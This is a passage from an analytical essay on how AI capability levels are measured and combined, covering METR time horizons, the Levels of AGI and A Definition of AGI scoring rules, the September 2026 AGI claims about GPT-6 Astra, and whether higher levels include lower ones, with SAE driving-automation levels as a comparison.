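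A simple baseline is to assume that the whole group does exactly as well as the subgroup. This gives an average error of about 0.07 on ICAR, which the models roughly halved. On TIMSS it gives about 0.13, and two of the five models did slightly better than that while three did worse. All five models' estimates also correlated less strongly with the true rates than the unadjusted subgroup figures did (0.53 to 0.71, against 0.83).

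For TIMSS, the correlation between estimates and results was about 0.59 in a group of countries that includes the United States, England and Australia, but about 0.02 in a group that includes Singapore, Korea, Egypt and Indonesia. Romero and colleagues argue that the method is therefore sensitive to cultural distance rather than randomly unreliable. Most people live outside the English-speaking countries, so this is a serious weakness in a method for estimating what the world's population can do.

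The models' estimates for the world also differ from each other. On ICAR, DeepSeek's differed from the real test-takers' results by 17 percentage points on average, and Grok 3's by 34. The two sets of estimates must therefore differ by about 17 points or more on average, and there is no true figure for the world to show which is closer.

Even a small error in estimating how many people can answer a question matters at the higher levels. If one person in 1,000 can answer a question but a model estimates 3.1%, which is three percentage points too high, the question drops from level 3 to level 1.5 with a base of 10. Estimates with an average error of 0.03 are therefore useless for questions that almost nobody can answer, though they are excellent for questions that half of all people can answer.

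If a model halved every success rate, all the questions would move up by the same amount and the fitted base wouldn't change. The base changes only if the error differs between hard and easy questions, and nobody has checked this against a real world sample. A tester would need about 10,000 people to expect ten correct answers to a question that one person in 1,000 answers correctly. The formula defines a level clearly, but the fitted bases are rough estimates. I would trust them to show that the scales differ, but not to convert a level on one scale into a level on another.

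### METR's time horizon

METR, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, California, measures a task's difficulty on a single scale, based on how long skilled people take to do it. An AI system's *time horizon* is the length of the tasks that it completes with a given probability, usually 50%. It doesn't measure how long the system itself works. AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

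METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. The tasks mostly involve software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can score them. METR pays professionals with about five years of experience to attempt each task, and uses the geometric mean of their successful times as the task's human time. The AI system tries each task six times, and METR fits a curve relating its chance of success to human time, which replaces the demand level.

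METR's measure resembles ADeLe's volume scale, which also uses the logarithm of human time, but the two treat repetition differently. On ADeLe's scale, ten easy sums on one sheet have more volume than one sum. METR doesn't count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could each solve one.

The times are less reliable than they look. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) report in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that 29% of the 228 tasks have no valid measured time, so METR uses an expert's figure instead. The professionals also start each task without background knowledge of the project, so METR compares a two-hour task to two hours of work by a new hire. Someone who already knew the code would probably be faster.

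### Horizons at 50% and 80%

METR's curve has the form

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *α* − *β* log₂(*t*)

where *p* is the chance of success, *t* is the human time, *α* reflects the system's ability and *β* is the steepness. At 50%, the left side is zero. At 80% it is 1.39, so the horizon has to be halved 1.39/*β* times. The flatter the curve, the more it costs to ask for higher reliability.

METR's page gives GPT-5 a 50% horizon of around 2 hours and 17 minutes. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), drawing on METR's results, reports an 80% horizon of 25 minutes for the same model. For Claude Opus 4.5, The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives 4 hours and 49 minutes at 50% and 27 minutes at 80%. METR doesn't publish horizons for higher success rates because measuring them would take many more tasks, most of them very short, but extending the same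 curves gives rough figures.

| Required reliability | GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 h 17 min | 4 h 49 min |
| 80% | 25 min | 27 min |
| 95% (extrapolated) | About 4 min | About 2 min |
| 99% (extrapolated) | About 30 s | About 7 s |

Raising the required success rate from 50% to 80% divides GPT-5's time horizon by more than five and Opus 4.5's by almost eleven. Opus 4.5's horizon is twice as long as GPT-5's at 50%, about the same at 80%, and shorter at 95%.

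The reversal may not be real. It depends on the two systems' curves differing in steepness, but Nguyen and Fithian found that giving every system the same steepness predicted results on held-out tasks better on 11 of 12 measures. With a shared steepness, a system that leads at 50% reliability also leads at every other reliability. The drop from hours to minutes doesn't depend on the curves differing in steepness, and the 80% figure is more useful than the 50% figure to anyone who needs reliable work.

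A model with a 50% chance of success on tasks of a given length may not have a 50% chance on each task. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

For newer systems, the main problem is the measurement itself. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, gives Claude Opus 4.6 a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. That interval spans 3.6 doublings, or between one and two years of progress at the rate METR had estimated, one doubling every four to seven months. As Lee (2026) explains in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, a system can be placed on the scale only if it fails some of the tasks, and Opus 4.6 could do some of the hardest ones METR had. When METR added an early version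 of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that any figure above 16 hours was unreliable.

### Whether human time tracks difficulty for AI

A time horizon is useful as a level only if tasks that take people longer are also harder for AI. Nguyen and Fithian tested this by estimating how hard each of the 228 tasks was for 26 AI systems and comparing the result with how long the task takes people. Difficulty generally rises with human time, but barely changes between about 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 is therefore a much smaller improvement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

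This also affects the 80% figures in the table, since 25 and 27 minutes both fall within the flat stretch. If a system's success rate hardly changes between 2 and 30 minutes, a slight drop in that rate could cut its 80% horizon from about 30 minutes to about 2.

Measuring difficulty by human time also can't show that a system is good at one kind of work and bad at another. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to areas such as self-driving and computer use. Horizons grew exponentially there too but differed in length, and METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude.

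METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one task, models had to design new tests for AI systems, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Progress remained exponential on the tasks that a program can check. A single time horizon would have to average over these results, while separate scales like ADeLe's can show them side by side.

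## How broad performance becomes one overall level

Separate scales can show that a system is strong at mathematics and weak at learning, but they don't give it an overall level. For that, a tester needs a list of tasks, a weight for each task or group of tasks, and a rule for combining the results. Four rules are common:

- *Every task*: the system gets the highest level that it reaches on all the tasks.
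- *Stated share*: it gets the highest level that it reaches on at least a given share of the tasks or abilities, such as 80%.
- *Average*: it gets the level into which its weighted mean score falls.
- *Weakest area*: testers group the tasks into areas, score each area as a whole, and give the system the level of its lowest area.

### One profile, four levels

Suppose testers give a system five tasks for each of ten abilities and compare its results with those of skilled adults.

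| Ability | Percentile overall | Percentile on its worst task |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 99 | 97 |
| Reading | 99 | 96 |
| Writing | 99 | 93 |
| Mathematics | 99 | 95 |
| Reasoning | 99 | 90 |
| Programming | 99 | 94 |
| Planning | 95 | 81 |
| Vision | 92 | 70 |
| Social understanding | 85 | 62 |
| Learning from experience | 55 | 20 |

Levels of AGI sets its cut points at the 50th, 90th and 99th percentiles. With those cut points, each of the four rules gives this system a different level.

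| Rule | Figure that decides | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Every task | 20, on the worst learning task | 1, Emerging |
| Weakest area | 55, for learning | 2, Competent |
| Average, equal weights | 92.1 | 3, Expert |
| More than half of the abilities | 99, on six abilities | 4, Exceptional |

Averaging percentiles is crude, because equal gaps in percentile can reflect unequal gaps in performance. The overall level also depends on what share of the abilities must reach it. If the rule requires 80% instead of more than half, the system drops to Expert, and at 90% it drops to Competent.

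The overall level also depends on how the testers list the abilities. Suppose they split learning into three abilities (learning facts, skills and a user's preferences) and the system is at the 55th percentile on each. The average falls to 85.9, which is Competent. Six of the twelve abilities are now at the 99th percentile, which is exactly half, so the "more than half" rule gives Expert. The weakest-area result doesn't change, but it would if the testers added one area in which the system did badly.

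Most people would also fail the strict rules. Half of all skilled adults are above the median on any one ability. If the ten abilities were unrelated, only one adult in 1,024 would be above the median on all ten. People who are good at one thing tend to be good at others, so the real figure is higher, but most people are still below the median on at least one. This is why Morris and colleagues expected the right share to be below 100%.

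### A Definition of AGI

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) sets a fixed list of abilities and the weight of each. It defines AGI as a system that matches a well-educated adult in the range of its cognitive abilities and in how good it is at them. In *Do we already have AGI?*, Todd prefers this list to the vague "wide range" of tasks in *Levels of AGI*.

Hendrycks and colleagues score AI systems on ten domains adapted from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human intelligence. Each domain counts for 10% of the total, and a total of 100% means AGI. The theory divides intelligence into broad abilities, each made up of narrower ones. Psychologists built it from more than a century of studies of which test scores rise and fall together, and most major intelligence tests now draw on it.

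| Domain (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

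These scores are out of date, but there seems to be no official score for a newer model. In August 2026 the project page of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only these two models. Adam Khoja, one of the researchers, forecasts in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025) a 50% chance that a company will release a model scoring above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. He later wrote that newer models had made him more confident in this forecast, but gave no new score.

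Hendrycks and colleagues specify kinds of task, with examples, and let each grader choose the tests. This makes it harder for a company to train its model on the tests, but two graders can give the same model different scores, so new scores are hard to compare with old ones.

The standard is also higher than "well-educated adult" suggests. Hendrycks and colleagues explain that a score of 100% represents someone highly proficient in every domain, and a college degree doesn't guarantee that. For example, a graduate who can't keep a beat would lose a point for rhythm.

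"A Definition of AGI" uses equal weights to favour breadth and acknowledges that other weights would be reasonable. Doubling the weights of knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics would raise GPT-5's score from 57% to about 66%. Doubling the weight of long-term memory storage would lower it to about 52%. These changes are modest compared with the effect of changing the rule for combining scores.

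### When an average hides a zero

GPT-5's 57% includes a zero for long-term memory storage, which is the ability to keep learning from new experience. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects that an average lets strengths elsewhere make up for a complete lack of something essential. Fourati's alternative is a family of means with an adjustable exponent *p*:

M_*p* = ((*s*₁^*p* + … + *s*_*n*^*p*) / *n*)^(1/*p*)

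Here *s*₁ to *s*_*n* are the domain scores. Setting *p* = 1 gives the ordinary average, and lowering *p* gives low scores more weight. The formula approaches the geometric mean (the *n*th root of the product) as *p* approaches 0, gives the harmonic mean at *p* = −1, and approaches the lowest score as *p* goes to minus infinity. Fourati's combined measure is the average of M_*p* over all values of *p* from −1 to 1.

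The first two columns below give Fourati's results, which start from 58% for GPT-5, one percentage point above the published total. The last column shows the same calculation with the score for long-term memory storage raised from zero to 30%. Fourati also simulates this change, under the name "GPT-6?".

| Mean | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | GPT-5 with memory storage at 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic (*p* = 1) | 27 | 58 | 61 |
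| *p* = 0.5 | 16 | 50 | About 58 |
| Geometric (*p* = 0) | 0 | 16 | About 55 |
| Harmonic (*p* = −1) | 0 | 0 | About 50 |
| Combined measure | 7 | 24 | About 55 |

GPT-5's low combined score seems to come almost entirely from its zero in one domain. With that domain at 30%, as in the last column, every mean is between 50 and 61. This explanation is simpler than Fourati's, which reads the low score as a sign that GPT-5 relies on a few strong abilities.

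GPT-5's geometric mean of 16 depends partly on an arbitrary choice. Any zero makes a geometric mean zero, so Fourati replaces zeros with one millionth of the full score. Replacing them with 1% instead would give GPT-5 about 39. No memory test is precise enough to distinguish one millionth from 1%, so the geometric mean shouldn't be used on profiles that contain zeros.

The result also depends on where one applies the mean. GPT-5 scored 70% for on-the-spot reasoning, but Fourati shows that this falls to 19% with a weighted geometric mean of the subtests. It falls because GPT-5 scored zero on adaptation, a card-sorting type of task that counts for a tenth of the domain.

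Fourati notes, as evidence for the combined measure, that GPT-5's scores of 10% to 18% on ARC-AGI-2, an earlier set of ARC puzzles, are closer to 24% than to 58%. This is weak evidence because ARC-AGI-2 tests abstract reasoning, and a percentage of puzzles solved has no fixed relation to a percentage of human ability across ten domains.

A harder problem is that the strict means underrate some people. A deaf physicist would score close to zero on auditory processing, and the harmonic mean would put her general intelligence close to zero too. Fourati would presumably answer that hearing isn't essential in the way memory is. If that is right, the domains need different treatment, and someone has to decide which ones are essential.

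Hendrycks and colleagues concede much of Fourati's objection. They write that a system scoring 90% overall but zero for memory storage would have a kind of amnesia, and they recommend publishing the whole profile along with the total. Khoja and Hiscott call a system "arguably only as strong as its weakest link", even though they are defending an average.

All the rules give the same result at 100%, because each domain contributes at most ten points and a system reaches 100% only if every domain is full. Below 100%, the rules can give different results. A system can score 95% with one domain at 50%, which matters for Khoja's forecast, or 90% with one domain at zero.

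Whether strengths make up for weaknesses is partly an empirical question. Developers already use a model's large working memory in place of long-term memory by giving it long records of earlier work. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and consider them expensive and brittle, especially for tasks that need context accumulated over weeks. If a workaround were reliable, though, a scale based on behaviour would have to count the resulting performance.

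An average is also less informative about an AI system than about a person. As IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It?* points out, an IQ score can summarise a person's abilities and often predicts success at school or work, but strengths in different abilities don't go together in the same way in AI. Someone who knows only that a model scored 57% can't tell that it got full marks in mathematics and none for memory storage. The average is still useful for tracking progress from one model to the next, but the lowest score is more useful for deciding whether to give a system a job that needs all ten abilities.

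### Grades and thresholds

Another way to avoid a single number is to grade breadth separately. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) treats generality as one of four dimensions of an AI agent, along with autonomy, efficacy and goal complexity. It divides generality into five grades, where Levels of AGI has only a narrow and a general column. To help match oversight to the kind of agent, it profiles the Go program AlphaGo, Waymo's self-driving cars, ChatGPT-3.5 and Claude 3.5 with tools. A self-driving car has to handle a much greater variety of situations than a Go program but does far fewer kinds of work than a chatbot. Levels of AGI has no column for this intermediate case, which the five grades can represent.

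Even with more grades, someone must set the pass mark a system has to reach on a task before that task counts towards its breadth. The made-up system above is Competent or better on ten abilities, Expert or better on eight, and Exceptional on six. Reporting all three counts would show its breadth at each level without choosing a combining rule.

Chojecki (2025), in *The Geometry of Benchmarks*, goes the other way and makes the weakest-area rule stricter. The proposal sorts tests into families, such as reasoning, memory, tool use and social interaction. A system's score for a family is its score on the worst set of tests in it. To reach a level, the system must meet a threshold in every family:

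*F*_*f* ≥ *θ*_*f*,*ℓ* for every family *f*

where *F*_*f* is the score for the family and *θ*_*f*,*ℓ* is the family's threshold for level *ℓ*. The result must also survive moderate changes to the tests. There are five levels, from AAI-0, for systems that need a human at every step, to AAI-4, which Chojecki equates with AGI and which also requires a system to keep improving itself.

The thresholds can differ between families, so they can make a low score matter less in one family than in another, somewhat as weights would. If the Expert threshold were the 50th percentile for learning and the 80th for everything else, the made-up system's overall scores would all meet the thresholds. But Chojecki gives no numbers for the thresholds and tests no systems, so nobody can yet use the scale to assign a model a level.

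Because a system's score for a family comes from its worst set of tests, a new set can lower that score but never raise it. A system can therefore lose a level when someone writes another test. Chojecki argues that testers don't need every possible test if similar tests give similar scores. They can then use results from a well-spread selection to put a limit on how badly the system could do on the rest. But similar tests sometimes give very different scores. Khoja and Hiscott describe an engineer who enlarged some ARC-AGI puzzles without changing their logic and found that models did much worse on them.

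### Does generality depend on the choice of tasks?

All these rules start from somebody's list. Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, argues that this is unavoidable, and that "this system is AGI" has no definite meaning until the speaker specifies four things:

1. the family of tasks;
2. their distribution, which is how often each one comes up;
3. the measure of performance;
4. the resources the system may use, such as time, computing and tools.

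Majumdar's formulas include two of the earlier rules. The first measures generality as the expected score on a task drawn from the distribution, which is a weighted average with probabilities as the weights. The equal weights in A Definition of AGI therefore correspond to a distribution in which each of the ten domains is equally likely. The second is the stated-share rule, which uses the highest score that the system reaches on at least a share 1 − *δ* of the tasks.

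For example, suppose system A scores 90 on mathematics and 30 on vision, and system B scores 60 on both. If a share *w* of the tasks are mathematical and the rest are visual, A averages 30 + 60*w* and B averages 60. A is ahead when more than half of the tasks are mathematical and behind when fewer than half are, so we cannot say which system is more capable in general without specifying *w*.

But some comparisons don't need a distribution. A third system that scores 95 on mathematics and 65 on vision beats both of the others under any mix. Similarly, a system that reaches the threshold on every task also reaches it on average, however often each task comes up. So the distribution matters much less for a system that is good at everything on the list than for an uneven one, but the choice of tasks on the list matters for both.

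Majumdar also argues that an arbitrarily small change in the distribution can destroy a system's claim to be AGI. This depends on what kind of change is small. Suppose the rule allows a system to fail 5% of tasks and it fails 3%. Replacing 1% of the tasks with others can raise its failure rate to at most 4%, so it keeps its level. A tiny change in the mix of tasks matters only for a system that is already very close to the limit. Small changes to the tasks themselves are a greater risk, because slightly rewording or enlarging every task could turn many successes into failures, as with the ARC puzzles. Testers can guard against changes in the mix by requiring a margin below the failure limit, but they have to vary the tasks to find out whether small changes to them cause failures.

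The paper also shows that no computer program can certify AGI correctly in every case. This does not rule out statistical tests with a known risk of error, such as Shieber's random conversations.

AGI is still a meaningful idea even though one has to name the tasks it covers. Majumdar observes that people aren't general in an absolute sense either, since they fail at large sums that are trivial for a machine. One can still ask whether a system does what people do if one specifies the tasks, and OpenAI's charter partly specifies them as "most economically valuable work".

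### The claims of September 2026

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Greg Brockman said of AGI, "For me personally, I do think we're there", although Business Standard noted that OpenAI made no formal claim of AGI in its launch materials. Three days later Jensen Huang announced that "AGI has arrived", according to Diario TI's *Jensen Huang afirma que Astra de OpenAI marca la llegada* (2026). Business Today's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* (2026) reported that Brockman shared Huang's post and added that the AGI era was beginning, whichever recent or upcoming model people chose as its starting point.

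AGI Society found that neither man had given a definition, a test or a threshold, so it compared Astra's published results with tests that researchers had proposed. Some of the results were these:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Astra's score |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Very hard mathematics | 97.6% |
| OSWorld 2.0 | Operating a computer | 72.6% |
| Agents' Last Exam | Realistic office tasks | 59.3% |
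| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Work through a command line | 57.9% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | Expert questions in many subjects | 57.2% |
| AutomationBench | Automating multi-step workflows | 41.4% |

On ARC-AGI-3, Astra scored 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the harness, so its average over the seven tests is 64% or 69%. If a tester set the pass mark at 60%, Astra would pass on the average. It would fail under the majority and weakest-area rules, because only three of the seven scores reach 60%. At a pass mark of 50%, it would also pass under the majority rule. People who accept all these scores could therefore disagree about the level just because they combine them differently. However, the scores aren't percentiles of human performance, so they can't place Astra on the Levels of AGI under any rule.

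Most of the public disagreement had other causes. Gary Marcus, an AI researcher and prominent critic of the industry, had proposed ten varied tasks with Miles Brundage and said that success on eight would be strong evidence of generality. He estimated that Astra could do one or two. By that estimate, Astra would fall short even if the requirement were six tasks, so his dispute with Huang isn't about the combining rule. Marcus also co-wrote A Definition of AGI, which uses a different list and an average.

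Others reached opposite verdicts by setting different standards of performance. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* (2026) places Astra at the first of four stages of AGI, under a definition that requires only effective work within a specific domain and under close supervision. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google uses an even lower standard. He told Musser, in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, that "we got AGI when we started to have language", because the first large language models could already attempt an open-ended range of tasks, however badly. Joscha Bach, an early AGI researcher, objected instead to the amount of data and computing that today's systems need, which in Majumdar's terms is a dispute about the resources allowed.

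Some of the questions need tests that nobody had published. The charter's standard requires comparing AI with people across most economically valuable work, which a handful of office benchmarks can't do. AGI Society found no direct results for Astra on many proposed dimensions of general intelligence. For the Imitation Game, Turing's conversation test, it could cite only evidence from earlier GPT models. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher, said in ACS's *OpenAI says the AGI era is here* (2026) that ARC-AGI-3 covers one specific part of AGI, and that the word "general" probably means there will never be a single test.

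How much a missing test matters depends on how the scores are combined. Suppose a model had full marks in nine of the ten domains in *A Definition of AGI*, and nobody had tested the tenth, long-term memory storage. Its average would be between 90% and 100%. If its weakest domain set the overall score, that score could be anywhere from 0% to 100%.

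## Why a higher level includes the lower ones

People usually assume that a system at one level also meets the conditions of every lower level, so that an Expert system, for example, is also Competent. On a *cumulative* scale, this assumption is always true.

A scale can be cumulative for two reasons. Its definitions may guarantee that every Expert system is also Competent, which a reader can check from the definitions alone. Or the definitions may allow a system that is Expert but not Competent, but no such system is ever found, which takes test results to show.

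*Towards an intelligent assessment system for evaluating the development of algorithmic thinking* (2025), a study in Swiss schools, explains that in assessment rubrics one level is higher than another if a learner who has reached it can also do every task that requires the lower one. In one of its examples, programming in a textual language ranks above programming in a visual one. The levels are therefore cumulative by definition, but a pupil who has only ever typed code might still struggle with a visual language.

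### The proof for percentile levels

When levels are set by percentile, a system that meets a higher level also meets the lower ones. Suppose a scale has 50 tasks and requires a system to reach a level's percentile on 80% of them, which is 40 tasks. A system that reaches the 90th percentile on 42 tasks is Expert. A score that beats 90% of people also beats 50% of them, so the system is above the 50th percentile on at least those 42 tasks and is also Competent.

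Let *F*(*q*) be the share of tasks on which the system is at or above the *q*th percentile, and let *s* be the required share. Raising *q* can remove tasks from the count but never add any, so *F*(50) ≥ *F*(90). A system that reaches the required share at the 90th percentile (*F*(90) ≥ *s*) therefore also reaches it at the 50th (*F*(50) ≥ *s*). The same reasoning applies when testers average the results or use the result from the weakest area, because they still compare one number with a series of rising cut points.

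The proof needs three things to stay the same at every level:

- *The tasks.* If testers used everyday tasks for Competent and professional ones for Expert, a system could pass the professional tasks and fail the everyday ones.
- *The required share.* Suppose Expert required 60% of the tasks and Competent 80%. A system at the 95th percentile on 70% of the tasks and the 30th on the rest would be Expert but not Competent. A share that rises with the level does no harm.
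- *The reference population.* If testers compared Expert systems with all adults and Competent ones with skilled adults, a poor programming system could be Expert but not Competent.

*On the Structure of Ordered Latent Trait Models* (Tutz, 2019) describes the same pattern in statistical terms. When a single result on an ordered scale is marked pass or fail at several thresholds, any passes come at the lower thresholds and any fails at the higher ones. For example, a score at the 93rd percentile passes at 50 and 90 but fails at 99, and no score can pass at 90 after failing at 50.

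Tutz describes a second way to guarantee the order, which is to let people attempt a step only after completing the earlier ones. The example is calculating √(9.0/0.3 − 5). A student who divides correctly gets 30 and reaches level 1. Subtracting 5 then gives 25 and level 2, and taking the square root gives 5 and level 3. The steps don't have to get harder. Many students would find the square root of 25 easier than the division, but nobody reaches it without dividing first. Levels of this kind are cumulative because of the procedure, so a student who stops at level 0 may still know the square root of 25.

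### Which steps the Levels of AGI guarantee

The Levels of AGI meet the three conditions only in part.

| Step | Does the higher level guarantee the lower? | What else it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Expert to Competent | Yes | The same tasks, and a share that doesn't fall as levels rise |
| Exceptional to Expert | Yes | The same |
| Superhuman to Exceptional | Yes, for tasks that people can do | The system must reach the required share on those tasks alone |
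| Competent to Emerging | No | The median skilled adult must do at least as well as an unskilled one |
| Emerging to No AI | No | Nothing would help, since an AI system can't be "No AI" |

The three middle levels all compare systems with skilled adults, so the proof applies to them once someone fixes the tasks and the share of them a system must pass. Morris and colleagues have fixed neither. Their example of a possible rule uses the same share, 90%, for every level, which would work. But they also intend each level to have its own clear metrics or benchmarks. If that meant different tasks at each level, reaching a higher level would no longer guarantee the lower ones. Their plan to keep adding tasks creates a similar problem, because a system rated Expert on a new list may never have been tested on the list someone else used for Competent. Testers can avoid both problems by using one list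 for all levels and retesting systems when it changes.

Going from Superhuman to Exceptional changes the comparison group from all humans to skilled adults. The higher level still includes the lower one, since a system that beats everyone also beats everyone with the skill. But this can fail if Superhuman also counts tasks that no human can do, such as talking with animals. Suppose the list has 100 human tasks, testers add 60 non-human ones for Level 5, and the required share is 80%. A system that does all 60 new tasks and beats everyone on 68 of the human ones passes 128 out of 160, exactly 80%, so it would count as a superintelligence. But 68 out of 100 is too few for Exceptional, and if the system does badly on the other 32 human tasks, it isn't even Competent. Morris and colleagues say only that a superhuman system *may* do non-human tasks, so these are best treated as extras that can't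 make up for failures on human tasks.

A system that reaches Competent also meets the bar for Emerging because a typical skilled adult does at least as well as an unskilled one on almost any task worth testing. There may be exceptions, such as guessing which part of an explanation will confuse a beginner, but they would matter only for a system that barely reached the required share of tasks.

Morris and colleagues describe their ratings as minimum performance, so they clearly don't mean Level 1 to have an upper limit. But they define Level 1 as performance "equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human". Taken literally, "somewhat" excludes every system at Level 2 or above, such as an Expert system, which is far better than an unskilled human.

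Other scales set upper limits on purpose. *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025) requires a self-revision score of zero at levels 0 and 1 and a score above zero at level 2, so a level 2 system can't meet the conditions for level 1. The autonomy requirement falls from at least 0.95 on scripted workflows at level 0 to at least 0.5 on bounded tasks at level 1. Removing the upper limits would let a self-improving system meet the level 1 condition on self-revision, but a level 1 system could still miss the level 0 threshold on scripted workflows. In this scheme, each family of tests has its own threshold at each level, and the levels are cumulative only if no family's threshold falls from one level to the next.

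Even when a higher rating guarantees that a system meets the lower levels, it guarantees only what those levels require. "Competent" requires median performance on most tasks but doesn't specify which ones. A user who needs one particular task done therefore can't conclude from an "Expert" rating that the system is even competent at it.

### Two ways to assign a level

Many scales use more than one measure. Each of OpenAI's five stages, for example, names a different ability, and the definitions allow a system to have a later ability without an earlier one. Testers then need a rule for rating systems with such gaps.

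*Agentic Visual Generation* (Huang, Tu and colleagues, 2026) states one such rule as a formula. It classifies systems in which a controller, usually a language model, directs the software that produces images, video and other visual content. A system's level depends on what its controller can decide. The last column below describes a made-up system.

| Level | What the controller can do | Made-up system |
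|---|---|---|
| 1 | Write the instructions for a fixed image generator | Yes |
| 2 | Choose which generator or editing tool to run | Yes |
| 3 | Look at a result and change what it does next in the same task | No |
| 4 | Use experience from finished tasks in later ones | Yes |

Writing *c*ᵢ = 1 when the system has the ability at level *i*, Huang and colleagues assign

*L* = max{*i* : *c*ᵢ = 1},

which is the *highest rung reached*. The made-up system is at Level 4. The alternative is the *highest rung below which nothing is missing*:

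*L* = max{*i* : *c*₁ = *c*₂ = … = *c*ᵢ = 1}.

This puts the same system at Level 2. Someone who chose it for a Level 4 label, expecting it to notice and fix a badly drawn hand, would be disappointed.

Four abilities give 16 possible profiles, and the two rules agree on only five of them, those in which every ability present comes before every missing one. Percentile levels that meet the three conditions always produce such profiles, so the two rules always agree on them.

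Only the nothing-missing rule guarantees that a system has every ability up to its level. A system at Level 2 under this rule has the first two abilities, but it may also have the fourth, as the made-up system does. Under the highest-rung rule, a Level 2 system has neither the third ability nor the fourth, but it may lack the first. The nothing-missing rule therefore suits a buyer who needs a dependable system, while the highest-rung rule suits someone checking for a dangerous ability. Huang and colleagues use the highest-rung rule, which is right for their question of how late in the process new evidence can still change a decision. They also record which lower abilities a system has, so readers can work out its level under the nothing-missing rule.

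*AgentStripes* (2026), a rating scheme for AI agents, comes close to the nothing-missing rule. It sets an agent's rating at the lowest of several limits. An agent that lacks any of four basics, such as protecting passwords and other secrets, gets no stripes, however capable it is. In a worked example, an agent whose other results would allow three or four stripes gets two, because the evidence that it behaves safely is weaker than even its own developer's test runs would provide. When an item is untested, the scheme sensibly calculates the rating twice, once counting the item as failed and once ignoring it, and uses the lower result as the headline rating. For an image system with the first, third and fourth abilities but an untested second, the same policy would give a range from Level 1 to Level 4, with Level 1 as the headline.

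A rating under the OECD's "most aspects" rule doesn't guarantee that a system meets the requirements of the lower levels, because the rule doesn't check them. The rule also put GPT-4o and the robot dog AIBO at Level 2 for social interaction despite their very different abilities. In problem solving, however, one advanced ability wasn't enough for a higher rating. Language models could already handle problems stated in everyday language, a Level 3 requirement, but the experts rated them lower because they were too unreliable. Subasioglu and Subasioglu's architectural scale allows a larger gap, since a system can reach Level 4 without the pillar that combines several senses through a body. They warn that such a system is not four-fifths of the way to true intelligence.

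If a higher level requires every ability from the levels below it, each level also needs a pass mark. *The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities* (2026) ranks five abilities of AI agents, from using tools up to common-sense reasoning, and notes that even frontier models occasionally make mistakes with basic tools. If a single mistake counted as a missing ability, those models would not reach even the first level.

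### Levels of driving automation

Morris and colleagues cite the levels of driving automation as a model for their own. The engineering association SAE International defines those levels in its *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021).

| Level | What the system does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 0. No automation | At most, warns or steps in briefly | Drives |
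| 1. Driver assistance | Steers or controls speed, but not both at once | Does the rest and supervises |
| 2. Partial | Steers and controls speed | Watches the road and supervises |
| 3. Conditional | Also watches the road and responds to events | Takes over when the system asks or something fails |
| 4. High | Also handles failures, for example by pulling over | Rides as a passenger |
| 5. Full | The same, wherever a typical driver could drive | Rides as a passenger |

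Each level adds to what the system does, and under the standard these elements are minimum capabilities. The functions therefore accumulate, but the levels themselves are mutually exclusive. A system that steers and controls speed together doesn't meet the definition of Level 1, which covers either function but "not both simultaneously". Nor can a feature be at both Level 3 and Level 4, since either it sometimes relies on a person to take over or it doesn't.

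A higher level of driving automation includes the functions of the lower levels only under the same driving conditions. Level 4 shuttles have run at airports for decades, on fixed routes behind barriers. A Level 3 feature that drives on open roads, in mixed traffic and bad weather, is technically much harder to build, and the shuttle couldn't drive there. SAE International therefore asks people to state a feature's level together with the conditions it is designed for. Level 5 is the exception among the automated levels because its only limits are those of a typical human driver, so it covers ordinary driving in any conditions that a lower level might handle. Similarly, the proof that a higher percentile level includes the lower ones fails when the tasks change.

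A car can also have several features at different levels, such as Level 1 cruise control, Level 2 motorway assistance and Level 4 automated parking. If the car were rated by its highest-level feature, it would be Level 4, and its owner might think it safe to sleep on the motorway, where it offers only Level 2 assistance. The standard avoids this by assigning the level to the feature in use rather than the vehicle.

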